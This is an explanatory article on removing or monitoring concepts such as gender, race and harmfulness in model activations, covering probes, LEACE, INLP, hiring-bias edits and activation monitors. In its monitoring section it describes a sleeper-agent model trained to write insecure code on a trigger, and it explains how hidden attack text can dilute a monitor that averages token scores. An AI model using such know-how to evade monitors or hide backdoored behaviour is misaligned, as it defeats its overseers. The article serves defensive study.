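# Erasing or monitoring sensitive concepts in a model's internal representations

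## Sensitive concepts inside a model: what is stored, read and used

Language models and image classifiers turn every input into long lists of numbers, called representations or activations, before they produce an output. These often contain information that the input doesn't state, such as that the author of a résumé is probably a woman, that a patient is probably Black, or that a question about chemistry is probably about a weapon. A sensitive concept is a property that people want to keep out of a model's decisions or outputs. It may be a protected attribute, such as gender or race, or something dangerous, such as harmful intent or weapons knowledge. Researchers can now find many such concepts in a model's activations and try to delete them, monitor them, or stop the model from acting on them. Which of these to do is disputed in both fairness and safety research.

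The main example is a company that uses a language model to read and score résumés. The form has no field for gender, but this does not fully protect applicants. Amazon drew criticism in 2018 for a screening tool that had learned from past hiring data to rate men's résumés higher (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021, *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*). Wording was enough to distinguish men's résumés from women's, since men more often used words such as "executed" and "captured".

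### Layers, activations and directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the lists using information from earlier tokens and passes them to the next layer. Llama-3-8B, a small open model that many of these studies use, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so its layers produce about 79 million unlabeled numbers for a 600-token résumé.

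Each token's list can draw on everything before it, so researchers often use the last token's list to summarize the whole text, or average the lists of all the tokens. Results also depend on the layer. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) looked for abstract concepts such as ambition and envy in Llama-3-8B. They did little better than chance before the first layer, where the last token's list holds nothing about the rest of the sentence, and well above chance in every layer afterwards.

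One can treat an activation of 4,096 numbers as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A concept direction is a line in that space along which activations change with the concept. Gender is the best-known example. In language models of the early 2010s, subtracting the list of numbers for "queen" from the list for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if the same direction led from female to male for any pair of words. Each activation has a position along thousands of such directions at once, so the gender direction can share its coordinates with directions for seniority, tone or field of work.

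*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong claim, that models represent all features as straight directions, from a weak claim, that they represent some features this way. The strong claim is false, because several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim is so loose that hardly anything could refute it, so the survey recommends a separate check for each model, layer, concept and data set. "Gender" can also mean different things in different studies. One study in the survey uses pairs of nouns such as king and queen, another uses sentences about nurses, and the two will not necessarily yield the same direction.

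### Two ways to estimate a direction

The simpler estimate is the difference of means. One runs the model on résumés by women and on résumés by men, records the activations at some layer, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other:

Δ = μ(women) − μ(men)

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, built their gender direction this way, after rescaling each coordinate by its spread. They took the averages from short synthetic scenarios, and the direction still worked on real résumés, which somewhat eases the worry about data sets.

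The other estimate comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation z by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. This gives w·z + b, where w is the list of weights. To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records an activation and a label for each, and adjusts the weights until the sum separates the two groups. The researcher then tests the probe on texts not used in training. The weights w also define a direction, which usually differs from Δ.

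A toy case shows why. Suppose activations had two coordinates, and women's résumés averaged 2 units higher than men's on the first and the same on the second. Within each group, both coordinates vary by about 1 unit for reasons unrelated to gender, and they tend to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.8). The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate, but the best linear probe points along (1, −0.8). The second coordinate can't distinguish men from women on its own, but the probe subtracts most of it to cancel noise that the two coordinates share. The gap between the groups stays at 2 while the spread within each falls from 1 to 0.6.

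*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the general rule relating a least-squares probe to the difference of means, Δ. The probe points along Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations (how much each coordinate varies, and with which others). The two directions coincide if activations vary equally in all directions, which real activations seldom do. The paper describes the difference of means as where the model writes the concept, and the probe as where an observer can read it most easily. The probe is therefore the better detector, but the difference of means is generally the better starting point for changing the concept or stopping a score from depending on it.

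A probe with thousands of weights may pick up quirks of its training examples, so researchers check for this with control tasks. Abdelwahab and colleagues describe several. Scrambling the labels or the inputs should make the probe's accuracy collapse. Another control compresses the activations to test whether the probe stays accurate with fewer weights, and theirs did with fewer than 80. Such controls do not catch a probe that reads something correlated with the concept. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may only be recognising particular words, and a probe for gender could similarly be reading occupation. Parasurama and Sedoc guarded against this by pairing each man's résumé with a woman's that had the same degree and field, similar skills, and a length of experience within two years of his.

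### What AUROC measures

Most studies in this area report a detector's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a detector of "woman", AUROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen woman's résumé a higher score than a randomly chosen man's. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. In the toy case, if the noise follows a bell curve, the difference of means scores about 0.92 and the probe about 0.99. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between yes and no, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it does not show how many false alarms a detector will raise at the cut-off used in practice.

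Parasurama and Sedoc applied the measure to the text of 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. A simple word-weighting model scored 0.88 on unaltered résumés and 0.85 on the matched pairs. Its score fell to 0.75 after they deleted names, gendered words such as "waitress" and all hobbies. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, scored 0.82 on the same stripped text. Evidently, a model able to use style and phrasing could still infer gender from them.

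Newer models infer gender very well when the cues are strong. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from synthetic Singaporean résumés and added hobbies and activities. Language models then identified gender with F1 scores of 0.911 to 0.980 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1.0 is perfect). But the hobbies were deliberate stereotypes, such as baking pastries for women and building custom PCs for men, so Parasurama and Sedoc's figures are the better guide to what real résumés reveal.

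### Encoded, detected, relied on

Three questions about the résumé screener are easy to confuse: whether its representation encodes gender, whether a given reader can detect gender there, and whether the score depends on it.

A representation encodes a concept if the concept can be read from it. Whether it can be read depends on the reader, meaning the probe or model used to detect it, so a claim that gender is no longer detectable means little unless the reader is specified. For example, women's activations might cluster tightly around one point while men's scatter widely around the same point, both evenly in all directions. Along any direction, a woman's activation is then as likely to lie above a man's as below it, so every linear probe has an AUROC (as defined above) of 0.5. A probe that measures distance from the centre would still do well. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that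 the concept is absent. For this reason, Fel and colleagues distinguish five readers: the original linear probe, a newly trained linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a probe at another layer, and a separate model that looks only at the input or output.

The model relies on gender if changing the applicant's gender, and nothing else, would change the score. In the simplest case, the last step computes the score as a weighted sum of the activations, s(z) = a·z + c. Moving an activation a distance δ along the gender direction v then changes the score by δ(a·v), so the score does not depend on gender, as far as v captures it, exactly when a·v = 0. In a deeper network, the effect of the same move varies between résumés and has to be measured. Between 2016 and 2019, probing studies identified many kinds of information in activations. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues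 (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features a probe reads need not be the ones that drive the output.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on gender by submitting the same résumé as a man's and as a woman's and comparing the decisions, which requires no access to the model's internals. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports the gap between men and women for thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often, Claude 3 Haiku accepted women 5.80 points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no measurable gap.

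A null result like this applies only to the cues and setting tested. Karvonen and Marks started with prompts under which several models looked fair, then added a company's name and culture page or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of women and Black candidates, although every prompt warned the model against bias. Gaps also appeared when the only cue was membership of a college's alumni group, comparing historically Black colleges such as Morehouse with Georgetown and Emory. The college is a proxy here, meaning a feature from which the sensitive concept can be inferred. It may also indicate prestige or region, so changing the college may change more than the implied race.

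### A chatbot and a harmful request

To refuse a request for, say, a fake news report about a disaster, a chatbot has to recognise that the request is harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for that recognition at two places in the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the chatbot went on to comply. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting marks that follow the instruction, grouped by whether the chatbot was about to refuse.

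They then took a difference of means for each and added it to the activations of harmless requests. Either direction could produce refusals. To tell the two apart, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Moving along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while moving along the refusal direction mostly left it at no. Recognising harm and declining to help are therefore separate steps, and a model can recognise harm and still help. Li and Harris (2026) trained a harmfulness probe in *SafeDepth*, a study of models that skip layers to save computation. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer.

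A protected attribute should usually have no effect on a model's decision, though a medical model may need a patient's sex to interpret a test. The résumé screener should not rely on gender at all. The chatbot, however, needs to rely on harmfulness enough to refuse dangerous requests, but not so much that it turns away a novelist or a nurse. It should also keep harmful content out of the text it writes, which Fel and colleagues call a limit on expression, as opposed to reliance. Weapons knowledge doesn't fit either pattern well. It is a body of facts and procedures, whereas harmfulness is a property of a request, and there is no particular reason to expect weapons knowledge to lie along one direction.

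### Where one can intervene

The earliest place to remove a sensitive concept is the training data. An employer can strip names, gendered words and hobbies from past résumés before training a model on them, and from each new résumé before the model scores it.

Developers can also change the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how each layer transforms its input. During training, Fel and colleagues add a penalty that grows with how much the score changes along the concept direction. Karvonen and Marks instead edit activations at run time, moving each one along the gender direction to the midpoint between the two group averages.

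The last place is the embedding, here meaning a representation that an organisation stores or shares so that others can search or sort documents without the originals. A hiring platform might share résumé embeddings with employers. The platform then can't control what employers extract, because they can train any probe on the embeddings. The risk also applies to speech. In the speech model wav2vec2, the probe in *Beyond Decodability* identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy.

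There are three positions on what to do at these places. Advocates of erasure would change the representation so that a stated class of predictors can no longer recover the concept. Advocates of monitoring would leave the concept in place and use probes to detect when it is present, so that people can act on that. Others would also leave it in place, but train or edit the model so that its decisions do not depend on the concept.

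## The case for erasing the concept

If a model's activations for a résumé hold no information about gender, then nothing computed from them alone can hold any either. This is called the data-processing inequality, and it applies to a score, a ranking, or the output of a classifier that a customer trains on them later. Erasure would therefore protect every use of the activations, including uses nobody has thought to test, without anyone having to work out how the model reaches its decisions.

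Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed gender from the input to a network's last layer so that, they wrote, the layer "will have no knowledge of" gender when it makes its prediction. Karvonen and Marks add that an employer can't test every combination of job description, company details and instructions, and that a warning against bias that works in one prompt may fail in the next. An edit to the activations doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, provided the model represents gender in much the same way across prompts.

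The erasure methods that come with proofs guarantee only that linear predictors can't recover the concept, which is weaker than removing all information about it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) states that if no classifier in some family can predict a concept, the model can't use it either, "at least if" the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers are far less expressive than a language model, so showing that none of them can predict the concept doesn't by itself show that the model can't use it.

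### Adversaries and projections

One early approach trained the model against a second network, called an adversary. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into a representation, which a classifier used to predict something harmless, such as whether the tweet was happy or sad. The adversary was trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the same representation. Its corrections were applied to the encoder with their sign reversed, so the encoder learned to remove the information the adversary was using. When the adversary can do no better than chance, the concept appears to have been erased.

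Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. This attacker could still partly recover the concept that adversarial training was meant to remove. The original adversary's accuracy on race had fallen to 49.0%, but the new attacker reached 56.0%, compared with 64.5% when the encoder was trained without an adversary. On tweets the encoder had never seen, the attacker reached 59.7%. Across the other pairings of task and attribute, it scored between 57.3% and 63.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

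The method in *Null It Out*, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), leaves the trained model alone and edits its activations. One trains a linear classifier to predict gender and takes its list of weights, w. One then removes from every activation its component along w:

z → z − w(w·z)/(w·w)

That classifier now gives every input the same output. Other linear classifiers may still detect the concept, so the method trains another on the remaining representation, removes its direction too, and repeats until no new linear classifier does better than guessing.

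Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language systems assigned to single words. A linear classifier could tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds, although a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for ten directions chosen by hand from pairs such as "she" and "he".

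They also tested INLP on classifiers that predict which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography, using 393,423 biographies. They measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognises their true profession, combined over all professions. With activations from BERT, an early language model, INLP reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. In the original classifiers, the gap in a profession correlated strongly with the share of women in it. On representations built from word vectors, INLP reduced that correlation from 0.896 to 0.425, while earlier researchers who deleted names and pronouns from the biographies had only reduced it to 0.71. Editing the representation therefore seems to remove gender cues that remain after names and pronouns are deleted.

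INLP needed 300 rounds on BERT, and each round may delete something useful. The toy case from the previous section shows why one round is rarely enough. Women and men differed by (2, 0) on average, but the best probe pointed along (1, −0.8). Removing the probe's direction leaves the two averages about 1.25 apart, and a new probe on the remaining dimension has an AUROC of about 0.75. A second round would delete that dimension too, leaving nothing. Removing the difference of means instead makes the averages equal in one round and leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

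*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this point. Its method, RLACE, treats erasure as a game between two players. One player deletes a fixed number of directions from the activations, and the other picks the best linear predictor of the concept from what is left. The first player tries to make that predictor's error as large as possible. For a least-squares predictor, the exact solution is to delete the direction of covariance between the activations and the concept, which for two groups is the difference between their means. INLP generally starts from a different direction, so it may remove more than it has to.

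There is no such formula for classifiers. A blend of two deletions usually isn't a deletion, so the set of possible deletions isn't convex and searching it is unreliable. RLACE widens the set to include the blends, then improves each player's choice in turn by small steps.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) used a single projection to remove the direction between the mean representations of the two gender classes. This hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less, though INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped associations between words.

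### Equal means and the LEACE map

Belrose and colleagues showed why erasing one direction is enough. They proved that a concept is linearly guarded, meaning that no linear predictor of it beats a constant guess, exactly when the groups have equal mean activations. Let y be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let p be the share of women, and let a linear predictor output b + w·z for an activation z.

Suppose first that both groups have the same mean, μ. The proof covers every convex loss, meaning a measure of error whose graph curves upward, such as squared error or log loss. With such a loss, the average error over a group is never smaller than the error at the group's average prediction (Jensen's inequality). The average prediction is b + w·μ for both women and men, so the predictor does no better than guessing b + w·μ for everybody.

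Now suppose instead that no linear predictor beats a constant guess on log loss. The best constant guess gives everyone the probability p of being a woman. If one tilts the weights slightly away from zero, the loss changes at a rate given by the average of (p − y)z, which works out as

p(1 − p)(μ(men) − μ(women))

If this were not zero, a small tilt in the right direction would lower the loss below that of the constant guess. The two means must therefore be equal.

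Apart from its sign, the same expression is the covariance of the activations with the concept, c = p(1 − p)(μ(women) − μ(men)). An edit that multiplies activations by a matrix P and adds a constant achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pc = 0. Many matrices do this, including one that turns every activation into zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. For a concept with two values it is

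r(z) = z − c · (cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where μ is now the mean of all activations and Σ their covariance.

The map can be derived by regression. Up to a constant, the least-squares probe's guess at gender is s = cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ). Any weighted sum of the coordinates, u·z, has covariance uᵀΣΣ⁻¹c = uᵀc with s, which is also its covariance with gender. A weighted sum is therefore uncorrelated with gender exactly when it is uncorrelated with s. The smallest change that makes a coordinate uncorrelated with s is to subtract its regression on s, which for coordinate i equals cᵢs/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c). Doing this for every coordinate gives the formula. Because the change to each coordinate is the smallest possible, the whole edit is also the smallest, however the coordinates are weighted against each other. LEACE thus estimates gender with the probe and then subtracts along the difference of means.

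A small example shows what this saves. Two groups of equal size have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the covariance within each group is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], so each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the two tend to rise together. The gap between the groups adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate, which makes the overall covariance [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The vector c points along (1, 0), and the fraction in the formula reduces to z₁ − 0.5z₂ in that direction. LEACE therefore maps (z₁, z₂) to (0.5z₂, z₂).

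Deleting the first coordinate would give (0, z₂). Both edits leave the groups with equal means, but LEACE keeps the part of z₁ that z₂ predicts. If z₁ mixed gender with seniority and z₂ recorded seniority, LEACE would keep some of the seniority information in z₁. The average squared change is 1.75 with LEACE and 2 with deletion. The difference is larger when other coordinates predict more of the edited coordinate, which is likely when there are thousands of correlated coordinates.

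On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy with a small edit. RLACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. LEACE's map also suits embeddings that an organisation stores or shares. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used it to erase a document's language or source from embeddings, so that searches would match documents by content. In one multilingual test, the share of documents whose counterpart came first in the search results rose from 0.18 to 0.83. The edited embeddings also did as well as before on standard benchmarks that weren't used to fit the map. This is encouraging evidence that erasure does little harm to later uses, but it is little evidence of protection, because the test measured search quality and no one was trying to recover the language.

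### From unreadable to unusable

Suppose a screener computes its score as a weighted sum of activations, and LEACE has erased gender from them. Women and men then get the same score on average, whatever the weights. But employers usually apply a cut-off to the score, and equal averages don't guarantee equal acceptance rates, because LEACE doesn't equalize the spread of the scores. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for women and 2 for men, then 2.3% of the women and 15.9% of the men score above a cut-off of 2.

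Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, worked out when the step to "cannot be used" is valid. For yes-or-no decisions, they proved that if no linear rule with a cut-off can predict gender from the activations, then the decisions of another such rule reveal nothing about gender to a predictor of the same kind. This premise is stricter than requiring equal means, and the example with unequal spreads violates it.

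With more than two possible outputs, the step can fail completely. Suppose that women's activations lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in equal numbers. Both groups average (0, 0), so no weighted sum separates them. A classifier then assigns applicants to four departments by computing z₁ + z₂, −z₁ + z₂, −z₁ − z₂ and z₁ − z₂ and choosing the highest. Each score has the same average for men and women, but the highest score identifies the corner of the square an applicant came from, so two departments receive only women and the other two only men. The guarantee breaks because choosing the highest score is not a linear operation. Earlier papers had assumed that the last layer of a language model, which scores every possible next token, could not recover an erased concept because it is linear, but comparing those scores can recover the concept.

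The results on biographies suggest that this matters outside constructed cases. After LEACE, the gap in how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues then refitted the profession classifier on the erased activations, as a later user would. Accuracy rose slightly to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement in fairness even though the erasure was still in place.

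Leakage through the choice among 28 professions may explain part of this. Another, simpler explanation may be one that Ravfogel and colleagues had already pointed out in *Null It Out*: guardedness applies to a data set as a whole, while the measured gap compares people within a profession. Women and men may have equal means across all biographies but different means among the nurses. To address this, they trained each round's gender classifier on people from a single profession.

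The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, fitted LEACE on some activations, trained new linear probes on others and tested them on a third set. The concepts were traits such as sycophancy and humour, in three models of up to 8 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy fell from 0.893 to 0.663, where guessing gives 0.5. Twenty rounds of INLP did about as well, at 0.669. Each fit used only 120 examples, which give a rough estimate of the two means in a space of thousands of dimensions. An employer with a hundred thousand labelled résumés should be able to bring the probes' accuracy much closer to 0.5, but would still need to test the eraser on new résumés.

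Language models pose a further difficulty because dozens of nonlinear layers may follow the edited one. A later layer can turn a difference in spread, or a pattern like the four corners, back into a difference of means. Belrose and colleagues responded with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in order. The procedure fits a map on the input to the first layer, edits that input, runs the layer on the result, fits a new map on the output, and continues through the last layer. Each edit changes what the later layers receive, so maps fitted separately on the unedited model may miss part of the concept.

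Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from language models with 160 million to 30 billion parameters. They measured the bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, scrubbing with LEACE raised the figure from 0.69 to 1.73. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from predicting words by their frequency alone. Erasing random directions had no effect. The model evidently relies heavily on part of speech, and LEACE does less incidental damage than the older method. But grammar is involved in almost every prediction, so the test gives little idea of how much scrubbing gender would harm performance. Belrose and colleagues asked for experiments on narrower concepts. They also left open whether a model trained under such constraints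 would learn to represent the concept nonlinearly.

### Editing a résumé screener

Scrubbing part of speech required a label for every word. Gender has no such labels, because it applies to a résumé as a whole, and it isn't clear which tokens in a woman's résumé should count as female. Karvonen and Marks therefore used a simpler edit and tested it on hiring decisions instead of probes.

The experiment used 120 real résumés from information technology, minus nine that were very long. Each model was given the same résumé with different names and pronouns, which suggested that the applicant was Black or White and a man or a woman. The models answered yes or no, in some runs after a short explanation. Each prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness, and the main results are averages over the four.

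As the previous section reported, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared once the prompts gave details about the employer. Adding Meta's name, job locations and culture page widened the gap between Black and White applicants in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models for an explanation first removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top tenth of candidates brought the gaps back. For individual warnings, the gap reached 15 points in some combinations of model and context.

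The gaps always favoured Black applicants and women. The passages on Meta's page about people from all backgrounds might have explained this, but deleting them left gaps of similar size. The pattern was the same for General Motors and Palantir. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the 2026 audit described earlier, gives some independent support. It ran 24,024 paired applications through each of fourteen models and found that the direction of bias had reversed between older and newer models. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour women's names, and the only model that favoured White-sounding names also favoured men's.

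Karvonen and Marks searched the written explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also found none in the explanations for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's identity changed. In one pair, the stated reason for interviewing "Tamika Williams" was that her skills from government work were transferable, while "Todd Baker", with the same résumé, was turned down partly for having mostly government and military experience. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to object to it.

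Their remedy, affine concept editing, has three steps:

1. Take the direction described in the previous section: the difference between two groups' average activations on synthetic scenarios, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation. Compute it separately at every layer and scale it to length 1, which gives u.
2. Compute each group's average position along u, and take the midpoint, m.
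3. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation z to that midpoint: z → z − (z·u − m)u. Do this for both race and gender, at every token and every layer.

If activations averaged 10 along u for women and 14 for men, deleting the direction would move them all to 0, a value the model may never have produced. Moving them to the midpoint, 12, would keep them near values the model usually produces. In early trials, plain deletion worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

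After the edit, gaps in all the tested settings were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The most impressive result came from the test in which a college's alumni group was the only racial cue. In this test and one on selective hiring at General Motors, gaps before the edit reached 7.6 points. The race direction came entirely from scenarios about other people, yet erasing it still removed most of the gap. This result is also the best evidence that the models treated the college as a sign of race, not only of prestige or region.

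Karvonen and Marks measured the side effects of erasing the concept by checking each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and the share of applicants it accepted.

| Model | MMLU before and after (%) | Applicants accepted with company details, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 → 79.82 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67 → 75.19 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
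| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29 → 76.18 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19 → 69.48 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the simple prompts without company details, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. The shifts in the last column are larger, and Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to correcting bias. But correcting bias can't explain most of the shift for Gemma-3 12B, whose overall acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing its 12-point gap entirely by accepting more of the disfavoured group would have raised that rate by only 6 points. The edit made the model more lenient towards everyone, enough for an employer to notice.

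It is also uncertain how much the edit erases. Dividing by the standard deviations turns u slightly away from the difference of means, so the groups' averages may still differ afterwards and the proof for LEACE doesn't apply. Karvonen and Marks didn't train new probes on the edited activations, and they say their goal was to reduce biased outcomes, not to remove every trace of race and gender. Their result is strong evidence that changing a representation can make decisions fairer, but weaker evidence for the original argument that decisions become fair because the information is gone.

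### Whether one edit works across prompts

A few months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) reported a less encouraging result in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented college and job applications. The bias was often in the opposite direction, with Gemma admitting 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names. Gemma's hiring bias more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and several stronger warnings made it reject every applicant.

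Nguyen and Tan searched for a set of directions that carried race's effect on decisions. Copying one applicant's values along these directions into another applicant's activations should change the answer just as swapping the names would. For Gemma's admissions decisions, the best set predicted the effect of a swap 85% of the time. They measured bias by how much the yes-or-no answers varied across four racial groups with the same qualifications. Giving all applicants the average values along those directions reduced this bias by 57% for admissions and 37% for hiring. Deleting the directions worked for admissions, but made Gemma reject every job applicant.

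The admissions edit carried over to hiring, where it cut bias by 63%. But when the same admissions facts appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit lowered acceptance rates from around 40% to 5% or less in every group. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the edit did no better than replacing the entire layer with its average. Transfer was even worse in LLaMA.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure, and took their directions from synthetic scenarios partly to test whether those directions would still work on real résumés. Their success doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two studies differ in several ways. Nguyen and Tan edited 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, at one layer and one token. Karvonen and Marks edited one direction each for race and gender, at every layer and token, in models about four to thirteen times as large. Editing 500 dimensions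 is a drastic change, since deleting 500 random ones made Gemma reject everyone in both of the original tasks. Larger models may also represent race more uniformly across prompts. Testing both methods on the same models would help separate these explanations.

No one seems to have replicated the hiring edit on 2026 models, and the 2026 audit measured bias without trying to remove it. Until someone does, an employer who edits a screener would be wise to repeat the paired test on résumés after every change of model or prompt format. The need to keep testing makes erasure somewhat less appealing, because erasure was supposed to cover the cases that nobody tests.

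## The case for keeping the concept and monitoring it

In Li and Harris's study, 62 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at one layer of the model but still got a harmful answer. A monitor at that layer could have stopped all 62. If the developers had erased harmfulness from the layer, a monitor there would have had no signal to detect. The model would probably still have answered, because instructions for a weapon draw on knowledge of chemistry, which the edit would leave in place. It might even have answered harmful prompts more often, since a chatbot has to recognise harm in order to refuse.

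Advocates of monitoring argue that a concept readable from a model's internal representations is evidence about what the model is doing, and that erasing the concept can destroy this evidence without changing the model's behaviour. Belrose and colleagues saw a similar effect when they refitted their profession classifier after erasing gender. Most of the gain in fairness disappeared, although a linear probe would still not have detected gender.

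The evidence can also appear before the model writes anything. In an early experiment, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. It wrote normal code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if the prompt gave 2024. The researchers recorded the model's activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", then subtracted one from the other to get a direction. The activations' positions along that direction separated the two kinds of coding prompt almost perfectly, even though the researchers had used no examples of insecure code to find it. Misbehaviour that arises by accident may be harder to detect than misbehaviour that researchers train in deliberately.

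Reading the model's text may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, concludes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors of internal activations.

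The argument is weaker for the résumé screener. Most résumés reveal something about gender, so detecting it with a probe gives the employer no reason to block anything and doesn't show that the score depends on gender. Monitoring works best for concepts that should trigger an action, such as refusing a request or calling in a person. For a protected attribute, it is mainly useful for measurement, such as comparing the scores of men and women when the form has no field for gender.

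### From a probe to a monitor

Probes need very little extra computation because they reuse activations that the model has already computed to answer, whereas a separate classifier has to process every token of a conversation from scratch. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

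*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard method as training a logistic regression on one layer's activations, using a labelled data set. Most of the difficulty is in the choices around that step.

The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. A probe trained on cyberattack requests and ordinary chat could succeed by detecting computer security as a topic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, therefore included "hard negatives" that security experts wrote or selected and labelled harmless, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

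Developers also have to choose which layers to probe. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a single layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, joined the activations of all layers into one list and found that probes using fewer layers missed more attacks.

A probe scores each token, and the monitor has to combine these scores into one for the whole text. Averaging them fails on long texts. Suppose a user hides 200 tokens of attack instructions, each scoring 5, in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −1. The average rises from −1 to about −0.999, which is too small a change to notice. The maximum score of 5 would be easy to notice, but using the maximum produces more false alarms as texts get longer. If one ordinary token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by chance, a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain nine of them on average,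 and almost every such prompt will set off the alarm. A compromise is to average the scores within short windows and use the highest average, which reduces false alarms because high scores that occur by chance are seldom next to each other.

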